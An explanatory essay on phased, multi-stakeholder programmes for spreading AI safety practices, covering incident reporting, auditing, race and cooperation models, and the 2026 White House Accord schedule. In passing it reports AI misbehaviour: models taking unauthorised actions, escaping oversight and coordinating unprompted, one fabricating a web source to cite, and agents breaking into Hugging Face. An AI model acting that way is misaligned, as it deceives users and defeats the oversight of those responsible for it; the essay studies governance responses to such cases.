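# Phased, multi-stakeholder programmes for spreading AI safety practices

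## What is a phased safety programme?

In a phased safety programme, a group of organisations adopts safety practices in stages, each with its own requirements and its own date or trigger. In AI, these practices include testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, reporting incidents, and opening the work to outside auditors. The programmes are meant to spread these practices beyond the few organisations that already follow them. A programme is multi-stakeholder when governments, researchers, workers, customers or civil society groups take part alongside the companies.

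The case for spreading existing safety practices is that companies do not do everything experts already know how to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an expert statement, holds that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It adds that better methods will not be enough unless developers also have stronger incentives to use them and someone holds them to account.

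### Terms

A developer is an organisation, such as OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), that trains AI models. A deployer uses another organisation's model in its own products or work. GitLab is a deployer when the AI features and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) on its software-development platform run on another company's model. Its role in safety differs from OpenAI's. According to GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026), each of its agents runs under an explicit identity, has limited tools and permissions, and leaves a trail that an auditor can follow.

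A safety practice is a repeatable activity meant to reduce harm from AI. This section uses incident reporting as its running example. OpenAI adopted a version of it in September 2026. According to The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (2026), the company will report unauthorised actions by its models, escapes from oversight and spontaneous coordination between AI systems, at any point from development to public use and whether or not anyone was harmed. In one of the first six cases, a model created a source on the internet and then cited it in an answer.

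A milestone is a stated result that a named party must reach by a date or when a stated condition is met. For example, the companies that signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with the US administration, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

A coordinating body sets a programme's requirements, collects evidence and follows up with members. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group launched in 2023, does part of this job for companies that build frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. In March 2025 its member firms signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier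 AI Risks* (2026) explains how the Forum built the legal and technical channels for sharing and began with a pilot among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The brief does not describe a procedure for dealing with members that sign the agreement but share no information.

### The parts of a programme

A complete programme has members, a measured starting point, stages, evidence, a checker, and a consequence for missing a stage. Real schemes often have only some of these. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including the chip-maker Nvidia, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) for security incidents involving AI agents. Under the draft terms, described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), developers, deployers, cloud providers, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure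 could take part, with government agencies as observers. As evidence, members would preserve the prompts, the record of the agent's steps, its tool calls and its permissions. They would submit a first confidential report within four business days, publish a factual account within 30 days where appropriate, and provide an update on repairs within 90 days.

Those deadlines are not stages, because a stage raises the obligation itself. The deadlines run from each incident, so a member in its fifth year would have the same obligations as one in its first week. SAFE also has no consequence for members that don't meet their obligations. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents the scheme as a way to learn from incidents without a focus on blame or enforcement.

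Measuring the starting point is easy to skip, and the information is hard to reconstruct later. Without it, nobody can separate what members achieved through the programme from what they were doing anyway. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, a China-based international organisation, offers a baseline for countries. It examined public information on 24 countries up to 31 August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Repeating the exercise in two years would show any change in publicly visible arrangements. A programme for companies needs a similar count of which members keep an incident log on the day they join and what they record in it.

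Someone other than the member should do the checking. The World Internet Conference separates three levels of checking: reviewing commitments and compliance records, testing how models and systems behave, and using technical verification such as proofs built into the hardware. Auditors can also be lax, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public assessments of the audits and the auditors.

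A member that misses a stage could be fined, but the coordinating body could instead publish its name or cut off its access to what the other members share. A government could also refuse to buy from it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends writing audit requirements into public procurement.

### Pledges, standards and statutes

A one-off pledge differs from a phased programme in that it has no stages. On 9 November 2026, several governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, backed a French-led declaration that called for independent assessments and better incident reporting. The official communiqué gave no timetable and no sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can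 it do?* that he had no objection to the text, but that it would fail without regulators and people to follow up. He also claimed that such promises have failed before, which can be checked against the record of earlier pledges, such as the Seoul commitments of 2024.

Some pledges are too vague for anyone to check. The Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III launched with AI executives in December 2026, ask developers and deployers to share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", as quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). No one could tell from that wording whether a company had met the pledge on a given day.

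A technical standard or framework, by contrast, can explain in detail how to do the work, but it has no membership or timetable. According to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology gives public and private bodies methods for identifying and managing risks over an AI system's life. A company doesn't have to join anything to follow it or tell anyone if it stops. A phased programme could use the framework, for instance by requiring members to apply it in their second year.

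A voluntary programme differs from a statute in that companies can choose not to join. Under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, for example, duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025 to every company the law covers. Phasing does not distinguish the two, since statutes can also take effect in dated stages.

Existing schemes do not always fit these categories neatly. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a voluntary reporting framework that more than 50 companies have promised to complete. IT-Online's *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026) reports that the OECD has extended the second version from large developers to smaller developers and deployers, and invites companies to update their reports each year. The framework therefore combines widening membership with regular evidence, but it does not require a company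 to do more in its third year than in its first. In the United States, a White House task force has called incident reporting a national security duty, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* reports that there is no stated way of monitoring compliance and no sanction, which puts the duty somewhere between a statute and a voluntary request.

### The idea in AI policy since 2023

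*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes that developers, together with academics and civil society, pilot practices that make AI development and deployment safer. Successful pilots could become best practices, then national and international standards, and eventually the basis for legal requirements. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they did not necessarily endorse every claim. The paper argues that self-regulation builds the skills and organisations that later regulation needs, but will probably fail to contain the risks of frontier models on its own. The proposal puts the steps in order but gives no dates and no test for when a practice is ready for the next step.

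In October 2023, days before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). It covers nine processes, six of which leading companies had already committed to that July, including model testing, information sharing and security controls. The government called the document "a potential menu" for a very small number of leading organisations, and said it should not be read as policy they must enact. It therefore has no members, timetable or body to check compliance. One of the nine processes, "responsible capability scaling", does have stages, which depend on what the model can do rather than on dates. A developer decides in advance which test results would count as crossing a risk threshold, and which safeguards it must then have in place before going further.

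Later proposals give reasons for working in phases. *The Last Vote* (2025), a framework for governing language models, lists four obstacles to doing everything at once: the public does not yet feel the risk, regulators lack technical capacity, companies resist when compliance earns them nothing, and rules written before consultation lack legitimacy. Early pilots would train regulators and win allies. The World Internet Conference also recommends controlled pilots whose lessons inform later rules.

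### Incident reporting over three years: an illustration

In this hypothetical example, twenty companies join a programme, twelve of them developers and eight deployers. A survey on entry shows that six keep a log of AI incidents, and no two logs use the same categories.

In year one the members agree definitions and start keeping logs, which stay inside each company. Definitions come first because, as the Frontier Model Forum warns, a broad one buries serious incidents under trivial ones and a vague one lets every company count differently. Agreeing them takes time. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with members' experts and lawyers to define what they would share. The twenty members can borrow the contents of an entry from the UK list, which covers what happened, where and when, who suffered harm, which models played a part,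 who handled the response, and how the company could have avoided the incident. They log near misses too. They take the rule that intent does not matter from the SAFE draft, so an agent's attack on a real system counts even if the agent was treating that system as a simulation.

In year two the members send confidential reports to the coordinating body, which removes the names and circulates the lessons. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, identify the problem that sharing addresses: people report a flaw that affects everyone to only one company. Sharing is also where members have something to lose. The Forum notes that companies hold back when they fear a penalty, a lawsuit or a lost advantage, and SAFE's draft has no formal legal protection for a company that discloses. (The Forum itself keeps the term "incident reporting" for formal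 notices to a public authority and calls exchange among companies "information sharing". The illustration uses the looser sense that is common in coverage of SAFE.)

In year three an outside auditor compares the logs with the companies' raw system records. Without this step the number of reports is close to meaningless. The number of reports *R* equals the number of reportable events *N* multiplied by the share *p* that members report:

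*R* = *p* × *N*

Suppose the coordinating body receives 40 reports in year two and 90 in year three. If members reported 20% of events in year two and 60% in year three, events fell from 200 to 150. If they reported 20% in both years, events rose from 200 to 450. The auditor can roughly tell which happened by drawing a random sample of system records and checking whether the reportable events in it were logged. If the sample contains 50 such events and 30 were logged, and members report everything they log, then *p*, the share of events reported, is about 60%. The same check on stored records from year two gives the earlier share, so the programme has good reason to require members to preserve evidence. The true *p* is probably somewhat lower, because the auditor also misses events that leave no trace in the records.

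The programme also needs a consequence for members that log too few events. A member that logs fewer than half of the events the auditor finds loses access to the shared reports until it passes a second check.

### Three meanings of "adopted"

By the end of the illustration, all twenty members have adopted incident reporting, in that each has a policy and a log, but together they report about 60% of events. Even a fall from 200 events to 150 would not show that reporting reduces harm, because members may have run fewer agents that year or newer models may have behaved better. The number of events is also not a measure of harm, since many do no damage. None of OpenAI's six cases, for example, had significant consequences.

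The Forum's sharing agreement is a real example of how these can differ. All the member firms signed it, so adoption on paper is certain. Eight months later, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, described the details of the agreement's implementation and use as unclear. In May 2026 the Forum wrote that shared information had led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms. This is some evidence that members carry out the agreement, but it is the Forum's own account and gives no figures, and the brief doesn't measure harm prevented.

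*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a study of what AI can learn from disasters in other fields, uses the term "symbolic compliance" for firms that appear safe by adopting voluntary codes but leave their core practices unchanged. Counting published policies would not detect this. An inspection might, and accident rates might show whether a safety practice was worth adopting. The evidence from AI and older industries includes all three measures, and a good result on one does not establish a good result on the others.

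### Three conditions to test

Voluntary participation, a coordinating body and public funding are the conditions on which phased programmes most often rely. Each could fail.

A voluntary programme may leave out the companies that matter most. Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance days after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, but as of October its members did not include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Sources also disagree about what happens to participants that go first. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that a laboratory that is alone in letting critics try to refute its safety claims takes on burdens its rivals avoid, and so falls behind. *The Last Vote* expects that well-designed phases can make going first an advantage. Both can be right about different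 practices, so programme designers need to work out the incentives case by case.

It is still an open question who runs coordinating bodies and whether they press members who fall behind. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to start their own standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The US government has set up a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share information about software vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*.

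Public funding could pay for checks that no single company wants to buy. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* suggests that funders reserve 5–10% of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims. This would spread the cost of verification, so that each laboratory would not have to pay to test its competitors' work. Anderljung and colleagues recommend that governments fund research on emerging risks and provide academics with computing power. Public money helps only if it pays for testing or auditing that the programme's members would not have paid for anyway.

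## Why would competing companies adopt costly safety practices in steps?

A developer that delays a model for two months of safety testing pays for the tests and loses two months of sales. If the tests prevent an accident, the public benefits, and so do the developer's rivals, since a serious accident at one company could drive customers away from all of them and bring stricter rules. A rival that skips the tests gets that protection without paying for it, along with a two-month lead. If every company free-rides in this way, they can all end up with less safety than each would have preferred, which economists call a collective-action problem.

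*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that caution can cost a developer more than the price of testing. The developer may also have to accept a less capable product, as when a carmaker limits the speed of a self-driving car, or decline to build a profitable one. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't race to cut safety. The paper's most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make them pay for unsafe products. These pressures are weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge the safety of a complex model, many of the people it harms never bought it, and the worst harms could cost more than any company or insurer could pay. Very little law targeted AI in 2019, so the gap between the two industries is probably somewhat smaller now, at least in the EU.

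### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so extra caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team receives 1 if it succeeds, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* (the "enmity" between teams) measures how much a team minds losing.

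Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all teams start at the same safety level. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning, instead of losing to an equally careful rival, is worth *s* × *e* to it. But with *n* teams it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and that win is now riskier by *ε*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

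*s* × *e* / *μ* = 1 / *n*, so *s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives a value above 1, every team chooses full safety. With *μ* = 1, the model gives these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

The percentages depend on the model's artificial units, so only the direction in which they change is useful. Risk rises with enmity and, in these cases, with the number of teams, although adding teams can sometimes lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability. Risk also rises when teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues describe how precautions could erode in a real race through a "ratchet effect",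 in which each team trims its precautions slightly in response to the others until none gains by trimming further. A phased programme aims to reverse this process, with each company adding a precaution because others have.

The harmful information in the model is about capability, so the result does not rule out programmes that ask members to disclose other information. Askell and colleagues argue that companies build trust by being open about their intentions and actions, and information about precautions falls into this category. A programme can therefore share incident reports and test methods while withholding how far along each member's next model is. The separation is imperfect, since a report about a dangerous capability also reveals progress.

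The model has no customers, regulators or later rounds. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also gives every firm a payoff of zero after a disaster, which assumes that a disaster hurts them all equally. A smaller accident would probably do the most harm to the company that caused it, and the model leaves out this reason for caution.

For very large shared disasters, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that companies race as if the risk were not there, however large it is. A company that expects its rival to release a dangerous system anyway expects the catastrophe whatever it does, so it competes for the prize. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in a competitor's own interest, arguing that advocates of racing may overestimate the prize and that racing makes opponents more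 likely to race too. The main question is whether one company's restraint changes what its rivals do, because if it doesn't, adopting practices in steps won't help much.

### How much trust does cooperation need?

Askell and colleagues set out the choice for two companies that can each cooperate, by developing responsibly, or defect. Let *a* be a company's payoff if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects while the other cooperates, and *d* if both defect. If it thinks the other will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperation is the better choice when:

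*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

The five conditions that favour cooperation follow from this formula. Companies cooperate more readily when they trust each other (high *p*), gain a lot from joint caution (high *a*), lose little if the other cheats (high *b*), gain little by cheating (low *c*), and suffer if everyone cheats (low *d*).

With payoffs of *a* = 4, *b* = 0, *c* = 3 and *d* = 2, a company does better by cooperating only if it is more than 67% confident that its rival will cooperate too. If a programme reduces the loss from cooperating alone, so that *b* rises to 1, the threshold falls to 50%. Both cases are versions of the "stag hunt", where cooperation is the best reply to cooperation and the obstacle is doubt about the other side. But if the payoff from defecting against a cooperative rival, *c*, rises to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and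 in a single round each company does better by defecting whatever the other does.

Making a step smaller does not by itself reduce the trust it requires. If every payoff in the first example is half as large, the company still needs 67% confidence. A small first step helps only if it cuts the possible loss more than the possible gain, or gives companies better grounds for trusting each other. Repetition can also help, because a company that cheats risks retaliation later. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis treats cooperation as all or nothing and assumes that each company can see what the other has done, but real companies can't easily observe each other's testing.

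### Adoption by threshold

When more than two firms watch each other, the order in which they adopt a practice matters. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person does. For a firm, it is the point at which the benefits of adopting a practice begin to exceed the costs.

Suppose ten firms have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, where a threshold is the number of other firms that must adopt external audits before that firm will. The firm with threshold 0 starts on its own, and the firms with thresholds 1 and 2 then join in turn. Adoption stops at three firms because each remaining firm needs at least four adopters.

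If one of the thresholds of 4 is lowered to 3, perhaps with a subsidy, that firm sees three adopters and becomes the fourth. The firm with threshold 4 becomes the fifth, and the firms with thresholds 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 follow in turn until all ten have adopted. The average threshold falls only from 4.6 to 4.5. Spending the same effort to cut the most reluctant firm's threshold from 9 to 5 would have left adoption at three.

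Granovetter describes a crowd of 100 people, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others have. If these thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each, everyone riots. If the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, only one person riots. He warns against inferring what individuals want from what the group does. By the same reasoning, an industry where three companies have adopted a safety practice could be almost as willing as one where ten have.

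His basic model has no exit. To extend it, assume that a firm drops the practice when the number of other adopters falls below its threshold. All ten firms have adopted when the firm with threshold 2 leaves for good:

| Adopters left | Others that each adopter sees | Next to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | Firm with threshold 9 |
| 8 | 7 | Firm with threshold 8 |
| 7 | 6 | Firm with threshold 7 |
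| 6 | 5 | Firm with threshold 6 |
| 5 | 4 | Firm with threshold 5 |
| 4 | 3 | Firm with threshold 4 |
| 3 | 2 | Firm with threshold 3 |
| 2 | 1 | None |

Firms keep leaving until only two remain, fewer than the three that had adopted before any firm's threshold changed. The damage depends on which firm leaves first. If the firm with threshold 9 had left instead, the other nine would have stayed, but if the firm with threshold 0 had left, all the others would eventually have followed. Adoption would be much more stable in an industry where most firms needed only three or four others to take part.

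The model gives every firm equal weight, although a leading developer's decision surely matters more to its rivals than a small deployer's. It also assumes that firms know exactly who has adopted and that none signs up and then does nothing. Granovetter doesn't explain where the thresholds come from. For AI, perhaps the most serious omission is free-riding. In the model, adoption by others can only make a firm more willing to adopt, but once nine developers are testing carefully, the tenth may gain more by rushing. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, list the temptation to free-ride and the cost of contributing among the obstacles that shared interests have to overcome in most explanations of collective behaviour.

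### Why small first steps may build trust

Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* studies two partners who are unsure whether they can trust each other. They jointly decide how much is at stake, and each can cooperate or betray the other over time. In the most efficient equilibria, the partners generally start with small stakes and let them grow. Their behaviour soon distinguishes trustworthy partners from untrustworthy ones, and two trustworthy partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were at the start. Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) note that microcredit lenders use a similar method when they gradually increase loans to borrowers in good standing.

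Completing a first stage is evidence of a company's commitment only if the stage is demanding enough to deter some uncommitted companies. Suppose half of a programme's members intend to complete every stage, and all of these complete stage one. If the stage is so easy that 90% of the other members complete it too, a company that passes is 53% likely to be committed, barely above the initial 50%. If only 30% of the others complete it, the figure is 77%. An uncommitted company may also bide its time, complying while the stakes are low and defecting when a major release is at stake.

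In *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project*, Marx and Matthews study projects funded by contributions that accumulate over time. For example, ten developers might split the 100-unit cost of a shared library of safety tests. If each is due to pay 10 units at once, a company that pays alone loses 10. If each is due to pay 1 unit in each of ten rounds, a company that sees a shortfall after the first round can stop, having lost only 1. Marx and Matthews show that a group can essentially complete such a project, even if members see only the total contributed, when the horizon is long, members have similar preferences, and they are patient or can contribute at short intervals. They don't show that the group will complete it. Frontier developers may not be patient enough, because a company that expects the race to end in two years has little reason to contribute now to preserve cooperation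 in year five.

### A laboratory test of gradual steps

*One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports a July 2010 experiment on gradual steps with 256 people, mostly students, at Renmin University in Beijing. The researchers randomly assigned participants to groups of four. In each of 12 periods, every participant received 20 points and could contribute either a fixed stake or nothing. If all four contributed, each got back double the stake. Otherwise, those who had contributed lost their stake. Participants could not communicate, did not know future stakes, and learned after each period only whether all four had contributed.

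The three main treatments had 18 groups each and differed only in the first six periods. "Big Bang" groups faced a stake of 14 from the start. "Semi-Gradualism" groups faced a stake of 2 for six periods and then jumped to 14. For "Gradualism" groups, the stake started at 2 and rose by 2 each period, reaching 14 in period seven. Two early sessions used a top stake of 12. A further ten groups repeated the Big Bang treatment with a higher show-up fee, to check that money from earlier rounds did not explain the results.

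In the final period, all four members contributed in 11 of the 18 Gradualism groups (61.1%), compared with 6 of the 18 Semi-Gradualism groups (33.3%) and 3 of the 18 Big Bang groups (16.7%). Groups that had just succeeded usually succeeded again when the stake rose slightly, with success rates above 90% under Gradualism, but fewer than half did so when it jumped from 2 to 14. Groups that failed once rarely recovered.

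The advantage over Big Bang is statistically strong. The evidence that small increases beat a sudden jump is weaker. Averaged over the last six periods, the difference has a *p*-value of 0.06, which narrowly misses the usual 0.05 cutoff. The registry entry by Asher, Nikolov and Ye (2015) came five years after the sessions, so it could not have committed the researchers to an analysis in advance.

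Ye and colleagues explain the result by players' beliefs about each other. In their model, a player contributes, whatever the stake, if they think there is at least a 50% chance that all the others will. Low stakes help because players think others are more likely to contribute, and each success supports that belief at the next level. A follow-up in which 24 people reported their beliefs was consistent with this, though the researchers call it only suggestive.

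The trust did not last when the researchers mixed participants into new groups. Those from the Gradualism treatment were 12.2 percentage points more likely to contribute in the first period, but the difference soon disappeared. A programme that keeps admitting new companies may therefore have to rebuild trust each time.

The result may not carry over to AI companies. Participants earned about three dollars each, while a released model can be worth billions. Groups were also small, and nobody could leave. If each member independently contributes 90% of the time, everyone contributes about 66% of the time in a group of four, but only 35% in a group of ten. Most importantly, the game ruled out free-riding, because a participant who held back got nothing from the others' contributions, whereas a developer that skips an audit may be able to release sooner. The experiment is therefore better evidence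 for practices that work only if everyone takes part, such as a common format for incident reports, than for delaying a profitable model.

Ye and colleagues point to a relevant case outside the laboratory, the OECD's 1997 Anti-Bribery Convention, which countries reached in steps after attempts at an immediate treaty failed. This case is closer to AI than laboratory experiments are, because companies in countries without strict rules could keep winning contracts with bribes.

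### What membership is worth

A programme can reduce free-riding by giving members a benefit that outsiders don't get. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, describe voluntary programmes as clubs. A company could take the same precautions alone, but only members share the club's good reputation, which one member can use without leaving less for the others. In their data on about 3,700 US facilities, joining ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, improved compliance with government regulations.

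A reputation for belonging to a safety programme is valuable only if members are more likely than other companies to follow its practices. Suppose a safe supplier is worth 10 units more to customers than an unsafe one, and the practices cost 5. If 90% of members and 30% of outsiders follow them, customers should pay up to 6 units more to deal with a member, so joining and complying is worthwhile. If only 60% of members comply, the premium falls to 3 and honest members lose money. But while the premium is 6, a member that cheats still collects it and saves the 5. Prakash and Potoski, in *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, therefore separate the decision to join from the decision to follow the rules, and expect monitoring and enforcement to influence whether members shirk. Askell and colleagues suggest that the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme may have worked less well than its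 nuclear-power counterpart because it had no regulator to monitor it and impose sanctions.

Stricter rules can also deter companies from joining. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash describe a tension in all clubs between attracting members and upholding standards. They also found that government programmes with the largest regulatory benefits tend to have the fewest members, which they attribute to programme design. A likely reason is that agencies ask more of members when they offer more. Stages might ease the tension by letting a company join on easy terms and face stricter ones later, provided the stricter terms do take effect.

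### The risk of stopping at the cheap steps

The main objection to gradual adoption is that companies may take the cheap steps and stop. Whether they do depends partly on when they are rewarded. Suppose a programme has three stages that cost a company 1, 3 and 8 units, and the company can call itself a member after the first. If membership is worth 4 units, the company gains 3 by stopping after stage one, breaks even after stage two and loses 8 by finishing. Suppose instead that customers can see which stage a company has reached, and that reaching each stage brings the total reward to 2, 6 and then 15 units. The company's net gain then rises from 1 to 2 to 3, so it has a reason to continue.

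The objection is also strong when later steps turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Keeping an incident log gives rivals little advantage, but a developer that holds back a finished model might lose its lead, so success with logs is poor evidence that companies will accept delays. Ye and colleagues describe an experiment by Andreoni and Samuelson in which pairs played a prisoner's dilemma twice. Starting small and raising the stakes worked best, but cooperation was still low in the high-stakes round.

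A company has less reason to stop partway through a phased programme when early work reduces the work needed later. For example, a company with two years of consistent incident logs has already prepared much of what an auditor needs, so it saves less by stopping before the audit. It has even less reason to stop if others would notice and it would lose something, such as access to other members' reports or the right to advertise its membership.

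## How should the stages and deadlines be set?

A company is less likely to stop after the easy early steps if the later ones have deadlines and someone checks whether it has met them. Programme designers therefore have to decide what changes from one stage to the next, when each stage begins, and what evidence would show that a member has reached it.

### Four ways to divide a programme into stages

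A programme can add one safety practice at a time. A company might write a policy in the first year, introduce controls to carry it out in the second, and have those controls externally audited in the third. This order gives the auditor something to examine, and the company learns from each step before it pays for the next. But the best evidence comes last, so a company could follow a policy with a serious gap for two years, and release several models in that time, before an auditor noticed.

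A programme can instead start with the largest developers and bring in smaller ones later. The largest usually have the most capable models and the most money for safety work, and a coordinating body can follow up with six companies more easily than with sixty. But smaller companies may catch up before the requirements apply to them. Suppose the leading developers need audits from January 2027 and everyone else from January 2030. A developer one year behind would reach the leaders' January 2027 capabilities in January 2028, then go two years without the audits the leaders needed at that level. A fixed list of named companies makes this worse because it goes out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* instead counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, so the group grows as companies catch up.

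A programme can also introduce every practice on the first day and raise the standard of proof over time, from a company's own report to an outside check. This avoids delaying any practice, and the coordinating body can learn from early reports which questions members understand differently. But while the programme accepts self-reports alone, a careless company can file the same report as a careful one. If customers accept those reports too, members have little reason to want anything stricter.

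Finally, a programme can start as voluntary and later become law, as Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023. Legislators can then see which requirements worked before imposing them on everyone. However, the companies can't promise what a legislature will do, and an active voluntary programme may persuade politicians that they don't need a law. Some companies may also refuse to join if they expect their promises to become legal duties.

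A programme can mix these approaches. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a basic level of audit for frontier developers generally and a more thorough one for those closest to the state of the art. This divides developers by both size of risk and strength of evidence.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes much of the text, which describes four layers of control:

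- Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. The monitoring covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company must also ensure that its models do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team makes sure that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
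- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal staff and the outside auditor, and oversees repairs.

Each layer is partly a check on the ones before it. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that companies in finance, healthcare and other industries already use similar arrangements. But the Accord has no penalties, and no federal agency supervises it. It also doesn't specify what a board committee should do if an auditor finds a serious problem.

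The Accord also had no dates at first. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, without saying how often, and the text says it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law "over time". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the Accord is written on behalf of companies "training and deploying" frontier models. Far more companies deploy such models than train them, and it isn't clear whether deployers will adopt the Accord.

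On 3 December, 65 days later, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories, and the White House announced a schedule with dates. (The December statement lists SpaceX where the September document listed xAI.) The news outlet Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), says the meeting "adds heft to the agreement", which it calls nonbinding.

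According to the Reuters report in The Standard, each company should form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies should also announce a process for introducing internal controls by then. TNOnline's *EUA*, a Brazilian news report on the statement, describes this announcement as a roadmap and timeline for technical controls in critical areas, including cybersecurity and biosecurity. These roadmaps could supply the later stages that the schedule lacks.

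Two more items are due by 31 January 2027. According to the White House, the signatories "committed to having in place" minimum standards for their internal controls, but each company only "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance with the Accord. The second wording may be softer because executives can't always dictate when independent directors meet.

The White House released the statement before either deadline had passed, so it is evidence only of what the companies planned to do.

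The companies are due to hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards to be audited against. If an auditor spends January helping to write those standards, it will later have to judge its own work. TNOnline reports that the companies also stressed the need for standards on how to audit internal controls, but it gives no date for them.

### Testing each milestone

A milestone is specific enough to enforce when it is clear who acts, what they produce, by when, what evidence they provide, who checks that evidence, and what happens if they miss the milestone. The table applies these six criteria to the Accord's schedule, as Reuters and TNOnline reported it.

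| Milestone | Who acts | Result | Deadline | Evidence | Who checks | After a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team | Each company | A team | 31 Dec 2026 | Not stated | Board committee, if it meets | Not stated |
| Hire an external auditor | Each company | A contract | 31 Dec 2026 | Not stated | Board committee, if it meets | Not stated |
| Announce how controls will be introduced | The companies, jointly or separately | A roadmap and timeline | 31 Dec 2026 | The announcement | Anyone who reads it | Not stated |
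| Set minimum standards for controls | The signatories, jointly or separately | Minimum standards | 31 Jan 2027 | Not stated | Board committee, if it meets | Not stated |
| Review compliance | Each company's board committee | A meeting | 31 Jan 2027 ("will aim to") | Not stated | Nobody named | Not stated |

The schedule sets dates well and says reasonably well who acts, but it deals badly with everything that happens afterwards. The roadmap is the only result outsiders can be sure of seeing. The board committee is the closest thing to a reviewer, but its meeting is the one item the companies only aim to achieve. If the committee doesn't meet, nobody named in the schedule reviews the rest.

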